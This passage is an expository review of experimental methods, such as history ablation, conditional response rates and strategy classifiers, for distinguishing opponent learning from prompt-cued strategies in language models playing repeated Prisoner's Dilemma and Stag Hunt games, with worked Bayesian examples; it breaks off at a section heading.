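# Experiments that tell learning about an opponent from a strategy set by the prompt in language-model game studies

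## Updating on an opponent versus following a strategy set by the prompt

In a repeated game, two players face the same simple choice many times, and in each round they earn points that depend on what both chose. Economists have long used these games to study cooperation between people. Since about 2023, researchers have also had large language models play them, usually to find out whether a model cooperates, retaliates or adapts to its opponent.

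It is hard to show that a model has adapted to its opponent, because a strategy set by the prompt can produce the same moves. Suppose a model starts out cooperating and stops after a few betrayals. It may have inferred what kind of opponent it faces. Or the prompt may have elicited a strategy that the model's training text associates with games of that description and that already includes a response to betrayal. These explanations predict different moves against an opponent for whom that response is wrong. Researchers try to distinguish them by cutting, reordering or replacing the record of earlier moves, swapping the opponent, or asking the model what it expects the opponent to do.

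### How a repeated-game study runs

The model in these studies is frozen, so its weights (the numerical parameters set by training) do not change during play. It also retains nothing between calls, so it can learn about an opponent only from the text in its prompt. This is usually called in-context learning. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as building new predictors from examples in the input without updating the parameters.

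Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, used a procedure that later studies broadly share. A program sends the model a prompt containing the payoffs, written as rules in plain sentences, the record of earlier rounds, and a question. The model answers with the label of one option, and the opponent chooses without seeing that answer. The program then adds both choices and both scores to the record and sends the longer prompt for the next choice. Each simultaneous choice is a round, a series of rounds against one opponent is a match, and the record of earlier rounds is the history. Akata and colleagues ran ten-round matches and called the options F and J so that the wording wouldn't suggest which choice was friendly.

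Prompts differ between studies in ways that affect what a model could learn. The prompt in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) states the match length and the current round number. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) run thirty rounds but tell the model only that there is a 70 percent chance of another round after the current one. They show it at most the ten latest rounds, as do Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) in *Nicer Than Humans*. Matches in that study last a hundred rounds, so a model in round 60 cannot see the first 49. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) warn the model that players may adapt their strategies, although the opponents in their repeated games play a fixed strategy throughout.

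Experimenters studying learning often prefer a scripted opponent, a program that plays by a known rule, to another language model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* gives as one reason that every model then faces identical opponent behaviour. However, if the program responds to the model's moves, only its rule is identical. It will behave differently towards models that play differently, so those models will get different evidence about it.

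An experimenter can also send a frozen model the same prompt, including the match history, a hundred times without any call affecting the next, which is impossible with a human subject. The share of calls that return a given option estimates the probability that the model chooses it at that point in the match.

### Two games and a few scripted players

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. In the version Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube use, two cooperators earn 3 points each (R, the reward) and two defectors earn 1 each (P, the punishment). If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 (T, the temptation) and the cooperator earns 0 (S, the sucker's payoff). Within a single round, defection is dominant, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects.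 But if both defect, each earns 1 point instead of the 3 they would have earned by both cooperating.

The Stag Hunt has no dominant action, so a player's best choice depends on what they expect the other player to do. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes the story from Rousseau. A hunter can stay at his post for the deer, which the party can only catch together, or run off after a passing hare. In Skyrms's version, hunting stag yields 4 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always yields 3. Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by switching alone, and so is both hunting hare.

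The scripted opponents include always-cooperate and always-defect, which make the same move in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Fontana and colleagues note that it won Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournament of strategies. Anyone who has read much about the Prisoner's Dilemma has read about tit-for-tat, and presumably language models have too. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player first defects, then defects for the rest of the match. A random opponent cooperates with a fixed probability in every round, regardless of what the model does.

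### What the prompt fixes and what the history adds

A language model's strategy gives the probability of each action a, P(a | x, h), where x is the opening prompt (the game's name if it has one, the story, the labels, the payoffs) and h is the history. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, write P(a | H) for an agent's choice after a history H. Listing the prompt separately is useful for language models because the dispute is over how much of their behaviour comes from x.

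Under constant play the history has no effect:

P(a | x, h) = P(a | x) for every h.

GPT-4 came close to this in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players earn points only by choosing the same option but each has a different favourite. Against a program that alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. Akata and colleagues then shifted the payoffs step by step until the other option became the favourite, and GPT-4 went over to that one and repeated it just as steadily. The payoffs, which belong to x, moved its play; the alternating opponent did not. (Against GPT-3.5 it did give in now and then, so the constancy was not total.)

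Under a reactive rule, P(a | x, h) depends only on the latest k rounds, in a way fixed by x. Tit-for-tat is the case k = 1. Albrecht and Stone give an agent of this sort, which chooses its action using only the most recent observation, as an example of a non-learning player. Grim trigger fits the definition badly, because a defection in round 2 still determines its move in round 90. It is still grouped with the reactive rules because it tracks only whether the opponent has ever defected and estimates nothing about the opponent.

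In opponent updating the history works through an estimate. The player starts with a set of types that the opponent might be, and a prior probability for each type θ. After every round it multiplies the probability of each type by the probability with which that type would have made the move it has just seen, and rescales so that the total is 1. This is Bayes' rule. If oₜ is the opponent's move in round t and hₜ the history up to and including that round, then after n rounds

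P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) × P(o₁ | θ) × P(o₂ | θ, h₁) × … × P(oₙ | θ, hₙ₋₁).

The player then picks the action with the highest expected payoff under these probabilities. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) treats a type as a black-box program that chooses actions from the history of play, so tit-for-tat and "stag nine times in ten" both count as types. Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" in a closely related sense, to mean a probability distribution over what the player cannot see, such as the opponent's type, that suffices for choosing well. The estimate need not be Bayesian. In fictitious play, which Albrecht and Stone trace to work by Brown in 1951, the player estimates the opponent's strategy from the frequencies of the opponent's past moves.

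A history of play can also change a player's choices without the player learning anything about its opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fitted several mathematical models of a player to the choices of people and language models. One of these is a learner that tracks what its own actions have earned and does not represent an opponent. Such a learner can look adaptive. In the Stag Hunt, it can be distinguished from a player that updates on its opponent after a run of rounds in which it hunted hare while the opponent hunted stag. The learner stays with hare because hare has yielded a payoff of 3 every time and it has no experience of stag, whereas the updating player has reason to switch. Sohail and colleagues point out more generally that identical choices by people and language models need not come from the same inference.

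A cued strategy is any way of playing that the prompt x sets before the opponent has moved. It may be constant play or a reactive rule, so a model following a cued strategy can still respond to its opponent in every round. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that adds that defecting is a great strategy. It also describes a pilot that tested several wordings, after which the most consistent one was chosen. That guards against fragile results but doesn't guarantee a neutral prompt, since a strong cue would also produce very consistent play. Sometimes the game's name may be a sufficient cue. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) cites work by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos on a circuit inside a model that certain words switch on. In that work, the circuit suppresses equilibrium play when the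 Prisoner's Dilemma is presented under its own name, and disengages under neutral labels.

A model that is sensitive to the prompt may still be updating on its opponent. In the standard version of Akata and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single early defection by the other player. When they told it that the other player can sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round 3. The extra sentence may have cued a forgiving style of play. But it is also information about the opponent that an updating player should use, because a defection that may have been a mistake is weaker evidence about the opponent's later moves.

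A player that updates on its opponent also follows a fixed rule. With a given prior and set of types, Bayes' rule is a fixed function of the history h, so the same history always leads to the same estimate and, ties aside, the same choice. A frozen model can hardly be anything other than a fixed function of h, apart from the randomness in how it samples its answers. Learning about an opponent is therefore compatible with following a fixed function, and the useful questions are which class of function the model computes and whether that function still gives good replies when the opponent is new.

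### A worked example

In the Stag Hunt with Skyrms's payoffs, hunting hare earns 3 points and hunting stag earns 4q on average, where q is the probability that the opponent hunts stag. Stag is therefore the better choice when q exceeds 0.75. Suppose a player starts out thinking its opponent is equally likely to be a steady type, which hunts stag with probability 0.9 in every round, or a flighty type, which does so with probability 0.3. Hunting stag earns an average of 3.6 points a round against the steady type and 1.2 against the flighty type, so it is the better choice only against the steady type.

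Before the first round, the player expects stag with probability 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. The two actions tie at 0.75, so the player begins with hare. Each stag the opponent plays multiplies the odds in favour of the steady type by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each hare divides them by 0.7/0.1 = 7. If p is the probability of the steady type, the chance of a stag in the next round is 0.3 + 0.6p, which is above 0.75 when p is above 0.75. One stag raises p to exactly 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.9.

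Suppose the opponent hunts stag for eight rounds and hare in the ninth. The odds in favor of the steady type are now 3⁸/7, or about 937 to 1, so the player gives that type a probability of about 0.999. The single hare has barely lowered this probability, and the player still hunts stag, which is still worth 3.6 points. After nine hares in a row, the odds against the steady type are 7⁹ to 1, or about 40 million to 1, and the player hunts hare. A player that copies the opponent's last move hunts hare after both histories, because both end in a hare.

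| Opponent's nine moves | Probability of the steady type | Expected payoff of stag | Updating player | Copies last move | Always hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eight stags, then a hare | 0.999 | 3.60 | stag | hare | hare |
| nine hares | below 0.000001 | 1.20 | hare | hare | hare |
| eight hares, then a stag | below 0.000001 | 1.20 | hare | stag | hare |

A history of nine hares could not, on its own, tell the three players apart, because all three respond to it in the same way. A history of stags ending in one hare distinguishes the updating player from the other two, and a history of hares ending in one stag distinguishes the copier.

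A rule with a longer memory is harder to distinguish from updating. The rule "hunt stag if at least seven of the last nine moves were stag" makes the same choice as both the updating player and fictitious play after each of the 512 possible sequences of opponent moves in nine rounds. Changing the payoffs can separate them. Suppose the payoff for hare drops from 3 to 2, which lowers the threshold for hunting stag to 0.5, and the opponent has hunted stag in six of nine rounds. The updating player expects stag with probability 0.71 and fictitious play with probability 0.67, so both hunt stag, while the seven-of-nine rule still chooses hare. A player with an estimate of the opponent can apply it to new payoffs, but a rule based only on counts will not adjust unless the new prompt happens to cue a new count.

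Two players can also both update sensibly and choose differently. After five stags and two hares, the Bayesian player is 83 percent sure that it faces the steady type, expects stag with probability 0.80 and hunts stag. A player using fictitious play goes by the share of rounds in which it saw stag, 71 percent, and hunts hare. Neither has made a mistake, but only the Bayesian player knew that there were just two types. An experimenter who scores a model only against the Bayesian answer would wrongly conclude that a model using fictitious play had failed to update.

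Updating also does not guarantee a good reply to every opponent. If the opponent strictly alternates between stag and hare, each pair of moves multiplies the odds by 3/7, so the Bayesian player grows more confident that it faces the flighty type and settles on hare, earning 3 points a round. A player that noticed the pattern would match each move and average 3.5. The Bayesian player cannot learn the pattern because alternation was not among its types, and no evidence can raise a probability that started at zero. Kalai and Lehrer's classic result on Bayesian players, which Albrecht and Stone summarise, excludes this case by requiring that the player give some probability in advance to everything that can really happen. Under that condition, the player's predictions converge on the true course of play. In practice, it may be enough for the set of types to include one similar to the opponent.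 Albrecht and Stone also describe experiments in a pursuit game in which an agent of this kind did well with partners outside its set of types, as long as the set contained something similar enough.

### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is often a poor test

A player's moves can show whether it is learning about its opponent only if the best reply differs between the opponents it might face. That is true in the Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the opponent's moves ignore the player's. If the opponent cooperates with probability c in every round, cooperation earns 3c on average and defection earns 5c + (1 − c), which is 1 + 4c. Defection is therefore ahead by 1 + c, which is between 1 and 2 points, for every value of c. A player that has correctly worked out that c is 0.9 defects, as does one that believes c is 0.3 and one that has never looked at the history, so the moves don't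 show whether the player is updating.

Regret, the standard measure of learning in games, can also fail to tell learning from a fixed strategy. Park and colleagues define it as the gap between a player's accumulated loss and the loss it would have had from the best single choice in hindsight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that always defects against an opponent who does not respond to its moves has zero regret, even though it ignores what the opponent does. In the Stag Hunt example, always hunting hare gives up 0.6 points a round against the steady opponent, and always hunting stag gives up 1.8 against the flighty one, so no constant player does well against both.

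Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube show the effect in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They interrupted the model's written reasoning to ask which of five strategies the opponent was using. Against a random opponent that cooperated half the time, the model's answer at the end of its reasoning was correct in 26 percent of rounds, little better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. It still put a probability of 0.87 on the best action, which was to defect, because it tended to defect when unsure. Against tit-for-tat, where steady cooperation works best, the model identified the strategy correctly in about half the rounds but put a probability of only 0.35 on the best action. When it did cooperate, it had usually identified the opponent correctly.

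GPT-4's refusal to forgive is open to a similar doubt. Akata and colleagues had it play a program that defects once and then always cooperates, and GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. When they told GPT-4 in advance exactly what the program would do, GPT-4 defected in every round, which was also the way to earn the most points. From the second round on, a player with a grudge and a player with perfect information would make the same moves. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that defection can be the best choice even in the repeated game, especially when the player knows that the other will always cooperate and how many rounds there are.

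Models can also respond to the history when the payoffs give them no reason to. Fontana and colleagues tested three models against opponents that cooperated at random with probability c, across the whole range of c, and told the models to collect as many points as possible in the long run. All three cooperated more as c rose. Llama2 went from almost no cooperation to a great deal of it, with the steepest change where the opponent cooperated 60 to 70 percent of the time. Llama3 cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds at every setting below c = 1, and in nearly 100 percent at c = 1. The history clearly affects these models, but a player that understood the opponent and wanted points would have defected throughout, and under the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs its gain from defecting would have grown with c. Perhaps the models expected the opponent to return favours, or perhaps they followed some rule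 of reciprocity from their training text; their cooperation rates are compatible with either explanation.

Dominant actions are also common outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the example prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, the game has no name, and action B gives the model 9.6 or 7.9 points while action A gives only 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. If an experimenter draws a player's four payoffs independently from one continuous distribution, that player has a dominant action in half of all such games. A large set of random games with unresponsive opponents will therefore include many that can't test whether a model learns from its opponent's moves, unless someone separates them out first.

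The Prisoner's Dilemma is more useful for detecting learning about an opponent when the opponent responds to the player's moves, because the best strategy can then depend on what the player believes about the opponent. Skyrms considers players who either always defect or use a trigger strategy, which cooperates until the other side defects. With a 60 percent chance of another round, he finds that the repeated game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each strategy is the best reply to itself. The same is true with the payoffs and 70 percent chance in Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube's prompt. Against a trigger player, the trigger strategy earns an average of 10 points over the match and always defecting earns 7.33. Against a player who always defects, the averages are 2.33 and 3.33. A player limited to these two strategies should therefore choose trigger if it believes the opponent has more than about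 a 27 percent chance of being a trigger player.

Unfortunately, a reactive rule can now score well without estimating anything about its opponent. Grim trigger earns the full 10 points against another grim trigger player and loses only one point against always-defect, and tit-for-tat does the same. The experimenter could make estimation useful by adding always-cooperate to the possible opponents, since defecting against it for the whole match earns 16.67 points, compared with 10 for cooperating. But while both sides cooperate, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all produce the same history, so the model can tell them apart only by defecting. Against tit-for-tat, one defection followed by a return to cooperation earns 9.9 points instead of 10. Against grim trigger, a defection cuts the expected total to 7.33, because grim trigger never cooperates again. Albrecht and Stone mention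 the general risk that exploratory actions influence the other agent in unintended ways. A cautious player that updates on its opponent may avoid this risk by cooperating to the end, and its record will then match that of a player that always cooperates.

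## What records of ordinary play can and cannot show

Most studies of language models in repeated games let the model play and then look for a strategy in the record. Some plot the rate of cooperation by round. Others compute conditional response rates, or how often the model cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Still others train a classifier to match each record to a well-known strategy such as tit-for-tat. These methods can describe quite precisely how a model plays under a given prompt, but they are poorly suited to determining whether the opponent's moves or the prompt led it to play that way.

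### Cooperation by round

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against each other. At ordinary and high stakes, Claude 3.5 Haiku cooperated more as the match went on, while GPT-4o began cooperatively and then defected more. These trends alone do not show that Claude came to expect cooperation or that GPT-4o came to expect defection.

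Cooperation can change over a match without any learning. Suppose two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move by accident in 5 percent of rounds. They copy an accidental defection back and forth until another accident interrupts it. Average cooperation falls from 95 percent in round 1 to 67 percent in round 10, although neither player's rule changes. Stating the match length can also lower cooperation, because a model may defect when few rounds remain. Huynh and colleagues told the models how long the match was, and defection was more common in the last two rounds under most conditions. Only the first round shows the effect of the prompt alone, because the model has no earlier moves to respond to.

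### GPT-4 against three scripted players

Akata and colleagues set the pattern for much of this work. Their 2025 version in *Nature Human Behaviour* covers 1,224 ten-round matches between models, across six families of two-player, two-option games. It also covers matches against scripted players. The models are old (GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models), so the study is now more useful as an example of method than as a description of current systems.

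In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. The table compares GPT-4's defection rates with the rates that three known rules would produce. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player starts by cooperating, then repeats the previous move after scoring 8 or 10 and switches after scoring 0 or 5.

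| Player | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against a program that defects only in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The record rules out constant play, win-stay lose-shift and tit-for-tat, and it fits grim trigger exactly. But the nine defections against the once-defecting program were also the most profitable moves, so a player that was learning about its opponent could have made them too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes GPT-4 as a particularly unforgiving player, which fairly summarizes its moves but doesn't explain why it made them.

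The match against always-cooperate is more informative. GPT-4 earned 80 points when it could have earned 100. The risk of retaliation might explain why it cooperated in the first nine rounds, but it also cooperated in the tenth, which the prompt had announced as the last. GPT-4 therefore wasn't choosing the most profitable move, whatever it had inferred about the opponent. This favours the explanation that it followed a rule like grim trigger over the explanation that it was updating its beliefs about the opponent and trying to maximise its points.

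Akata and colleagues also varied the option labels, the units and the cover story. GPT-4 and the once-defecting program still cooperated with each other in at most 10 percent of rounds, except in two versions that paid in coins, so the result did not depend on a particular letter or word. But the payoffs still described a Prisoner's Dilemma, so these checks do not rule out a strategy cued by the payoffs.

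Records of play can also make a model seem to have learned less about its opponent than it has. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 stuck to its favourite option against the alternating program, so it coordinated in only half the rounds and earned 50 points, when matching every move would have earned 85. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 could nevertheless predict the other player's moves, and that it coordinated better when they asked for a prediction before each choice. Because moves can fail to show what a model has learned, some experimenters ask models about their beliefs directly.

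### Conditional response rates

A match shows how a model responds only to the situations that come up. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, therefore asked the models for their responses directly. Their prompt described a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, labelled the options L and R, and gave the outcome of the previous round. They presented each of the four possible outcomes to each model 50 times, and also asked 50 times for a first move. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50 for four of the models.

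| Model | First round | After mutual cooperation | After only the opponent defected | After only the model defected | After mutual defection | Closest known rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | grim trigger |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | generous tit-for-tat |

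GPT-5 fell between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift, cooperating 27 times out of 50 after a round in which it alone had defected.

None of these differences appeared in ordinary matches. Pal and colleagues had the five models play each other with the full history in the prompt and told them that the match would last at least ten rounds. Every pair cooperated throughout, so models with very different responses to defection left identical records. When the prompt gave the length as exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round, where defection scores higher whatever the player believes about its opponent.

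The direct questions show much more about the model's rule, but they can't show accumulated learning because the prompt contains only one earlier round. Adding a second round changed Claude's answers. It now defected after mutual cooperation if the opponent had exploited it in the round before that. "Forgiver" therefore describes Claude's answers to a one-round prompt and may not describe its play in a long match.

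The design can show how far the rule depends on the prompt, since the opponent's moves stay the same while the wording changes. Llama used generous tit-for-tat when the prompt mentioned "several rounds", but switched to grim trigger when the prompt gave a probability that the game would end after each round, whether that was 1 percent or 50 percent. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always, although the original prompt already defined the reward as total points. An instruction to exploit the other agent made all five models defect almost always.

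When researchers instead calculate response rates from finished matches, a player that updates on its opponent can look like one that copies the last move. Late in long matches, the Bayesian player from the Stag Hunt example is nearly certain which opponent it faces, so it almost always hunts stag against the steady type and hare against the flighty type, whatever happened in the last round. If an experimenter pools equal numbers of these late rounds against the two types, three-quarters of the rounds that follow an opponent's stag come from matches with the steady type, but only one-eighth of the rounds that follow an opponent's hare do. The player therefore seems to hunt stag after 75 percent of stags and 12.5 percent of hares, much as an error-prone copier would. Calculating separate rates for each opponent would avoid the mistake, because a copier responds the same way to both types.

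### Classifiers trained on known strategies

Huynh and colleagues used a classifier to study how stakes and language affect play. They ran 1,800 matches with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, in five languages and at three levels of stakes, and told each player that it had a cooperative or a selfish personality. To recognise strategies, they trained a neural network on 10,000 artificial records from always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, some with 5 percent random errors. The network labelled 98.4 percent of its test records correctly. (Fontana and colleagues used a statistical method with a similar aim, which estimates which known strategies best explain a set of moves.)

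Huynh and colleagues kept the 2,914 of 3,600 language-model records that they could label with confidence. They labelled 29 percent of these always-cooperate, 26 percent always-defect, 24 percent win-stay, lose-shift and 21 percent tit-for-tat. The share of always-defect fell from about 39 percent at the lowest stakes to 18 percent at the highest, where every payoff was 100 times larger. An evolutionary model of the same game predicted 97 percent always-defect at the highest stakes. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change any best reply or give any information about the opponent, so the shift must have begun with the numbers in the prompt. Later rounds may have amplified it, because the opponent was also a language model whose prompt contained the rescaled payoffs.

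The reported share of each strategy is less reliable. The artificial players met a random opponent, so all four outcomes came up often and the strategies were easy to tell apart. But two language models often settle into steady cooperation or steady defection, and then several strategies predict the same moves. Huynh and colleagues report that 24.4 percent of the retained records fit more than one strategy, and they count each of these records once under every matching label. Their counts imply that about 590 of the roughly 806 records labelled tit-for-tat also fit another strategy, leaving about 216, or 7 percent of all retained records, that fit tit-for-tat alone.

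A different method in the same paper assigns each round to one of the four strategies and puts tit-for-tat at 8 to 9 percent. By Huynh and colleagues' own counts, dropping the ambiguous records would cut tit-for-tat's share from 21 to about 10 percent, although they say each share would change by only a couple of percentage points. The share of always-defect falls under both methods as stakes rise from the lowest level, so that finding is much better supported than any single share.

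*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, applied the same approach and found that labels varied with the language of the prompt and the player's name. Agent 1 was mostly labelled always-defect, while Agent 2 cooperated more and responded more to the other player. Neither the language nor the name is evidence about how an opponent will play. The details of these results are uncertain, though, because the main text lists Vietnamese among the languages with the most defection, whereas the appendix reports the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese and the most defection in English.

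Labelling a model's strategy also assumes that the model understood the game. In both papers, the payoffs were penalties that players were meant to minimize. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku tried to maximize its penalties in the Vietnamese games with the lowest stakes. If a player reads these penalties as rewards, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperation and defection swap places. A model that was trying to cooperate would then be labelled always-defect.

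Even when the label is correct, we cannot tell from it where the rule came from. A model whose record fits only tit-for-tat may have taken the rule from the prompt, or chosen it after inferring that the opponent returns favours. It may also have been updating an estimate of the opponent, with best replies that happened to match tit-for-tat. The classifier has no category for a player that updates an estimate, so it must give it one of its four labels. For example, a player that correctly recognises always-defect and defects in response will probably receive the label always-defect or tit-for-tat.

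A model that treats different opponents differently hasn't necessarily learned about them, because a strategy can respond to its opponent even when the prompt sets its attitude. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares strategies that models generated when prompted to take an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Claude 4.6's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other but cooperated about 30 percent of the time with cooperative ones.

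### Novel opponents, distinct styles and written reasons

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, argue that models reason about their opponents rather than merely retrieving memorised patterns. They ran seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, in which strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. Ten scripted strategies competed with models from OpenAI and Google, and the last tournament added Claude 3 Haiku. The prompt gave the standard payoffs, called the moves C and D, stated the chance that the match would end after each round (10, 25 or 75 percent), and showed up to 20 earlier moves. The models had to write a reason before each of their almost 32,000 moves. The models almost always survived the selection, and Google's models exploited cooperative opponents more than OpenAI's did.

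A model could play these tournaments with a memorised reactive rule such as tit-for-tat, which has a reply to any sequence of moves and needs no knowledge of the opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros think memorisation would be of little use, because the published literature contains no matches against other language models, and because random opponents and uncertain endings make the best strategy hard to know in advance. But the scripted strategies in these tournaments faced the same language models and uncertain endings without any reasoning. A good overall score doesn't show whether a model learned about its opponents or followed a rule. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that models performed about as well as the best of 240 classical strategies, but many of those strategies are fixed rules. When the chance of ending after each round is 75 percent, on average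 three matches in four end after the first round, before a player can respond to anything its opponent has done.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also found that the models had distinct and persistent styles, which they take as evidence against simple recall of the literature. The styles may well be real, but models trained by different developers could also recall different strategies from the literature. The five models that Pal and colleagues tested already differed when they saw only one earlier round. Styles also change between versions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 newer models and reports cooperation rates of 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano and 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Across generations, OpenAI's rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent, which reverses the contrast that Payne and Alloui-Cros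 saw. Models could have distinct styles whether they follow rules cued by the prompt or update on their opponents.

The written reasons often discuss the opponent's likely strategy, so they seem to be more direct evidence. In the example Payne and Alloui-Cros print, Gemini is about to make its fourth move against generous tit-for-tat. Its explanation counts two defections and one cooperation by the opponent and predicts another defection, and Gemini defects. But generous tit-for-tat cooperates first and defects only after the other player has defected, so Gemini's own defections in rounds 1 and 2 must have caused both of the opponent's. The explanation uses the history but doesn't account for the opponent's reciprocation.

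Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models' reasons cause their moves, partly because they think the models could not readily have relied on memory. That inference is much weaker if a remembered reactive rule can cope with these tournaments. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Llama-4-Scout cooperated steadily in the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player is tempted to undercut the other, whether it could see two earlier rounds or 80, but its explanations differed. With two rounds in view, it wrote about the risk of punishment in the next round, while with 80 it described a long cooperative pattern and mentioned tit-for-tat. Reasons might still affect moves in other cases. An experimenter could check by editing the explanation, for instance by changing the strategy attributed to the opponent, and seeing whether the model then chooses differently.

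## Removing or shortening the history of play

A frozen model can learn about its opponent only from the text in its prompt, so one experiment, called an ablation, is to remove some of the earlier rounds from the prompt and see whether the model's choices change. If they stay the same, the model did not need those rounds, and if they change, the rounds mattered, but possibly for reasons unrelated to the opponent.

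### What each kind of deletion should change

In the simplest version, experimenters show the model no history, so every round looks like the first. They can also show only the last k rounds, or replace the log with a summary, such as the number of times the opponent has cooperated. They can delete selected records, such as every defection by the opponent, or let the model play with a full log up to some round and edit the log from then on.

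Removing or shortening the history should not affect a player that always makes the same move. A player that copies its opponent's last move needs only the latest round, so removing earlier rounds should not change its play. A player that learns about its opponent should play differently whenever the removed rounds contain evidence that the remaining rounds lack.

The Stag Hunt example shows roughly how large the difference is. Suppose the players have finished 30 rounds against either the steady opponent (90 percent stag) or the flighty one (30 percent). The table gives the probability that each player hunts stag next, assuming the updating player treats the rounds it can see as its only evidence.

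| History shown | Updating player, steady opponent | Updating player, flighty opponent | Copier, steady opponent | Copier, flighty opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | repeats its opening move | repeats its opening move |
| Last 2 rounds | 81% | 9% | 90% | 30% |
| Last 10 rounds | 99% | 1% | 90% | 30% |
| All 30 rounds | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 90% | 30% |

Cutting the log from 30 rounds to two makes the updating player noticeably worse at telling the opponents apart and has no effect on the copier. Removing the log entirely affects both players, so a no-history condition can't distinguish them. Replacing the log with a summary that only counts stags and hares affects the copier, which can't recover the last move from a count. It doesn't affect the updating player, because that player's odds depend only on those counts. Testing the same model with both a short window and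 a summary is therefore more informative than using either alone.

The window also makes no difference if the opponent hunts hare in every round, because the updating player hunts hare whether it sees two rounds or 30. And some fixed rules look back further than one round. A player can't apply the rule "Hunt stag if at least seven of the last nine moves were stag" if it sees only two rounds. A window test can therefore show how far back a model's rule reaches, but not whether the model is estimating anything.

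Experimenters usually run a separate set of matches for each window. If the opponent responds to the model, the matches diverge, and later choices differ partly because the opponent has behaved differently. With a frozen model, the experimenter can avoid this by stopping a match at one round, sending the model the full log and the shortened log many times each, and comparing only the next choice.

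### A window test against always-defect

Fontana and colleagues compared two history lengths to decide how much to show in their main experiments. They had Llama2 play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against an opponent that always defected, showing it either the full history or only the last ten rounds, and repeated each match 100 times. In both conditions, Llama2 settled into defection after about five to ten rounds. With the ten-round window it kept defecting to the end, but with the full history it soon started cooperating again, and it cooperated fully after round 50.

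Updating its beliefs about the opponent can't explain why Llama2 played this way, because the extra defections in the full log should have made it more certain. Copying the last move can't explain it either. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama2 prefers positive options and has trouble extracting useful information from long prompts.

Llama3 and GPT-3.5 showed no effect of the size of the history window. This is weak evidence about how they play, since ten defections in a row are already enough reason to defect. When the opponent always makes the same move, changing the window size can reveal whether a model has trouble with long prompts, but not whether it updates its beliefs about the opponent.

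The study then adopted a ten-round window, which also produced steady defection, the only logical play against this opponent according to Fontana and colleagues. Choosing a window this way is reasonable for finding a prompt that a model can handle, but it selects the prompt by the behaviour under study. The prompt also stated the players' point totals, which made Llama2 much better at answering questions about the state of the game. An experimenter who shortens a log should check such totals too, because if they cover the whole match, they still contain information about the rounds outside the window.

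### Nine history lengths

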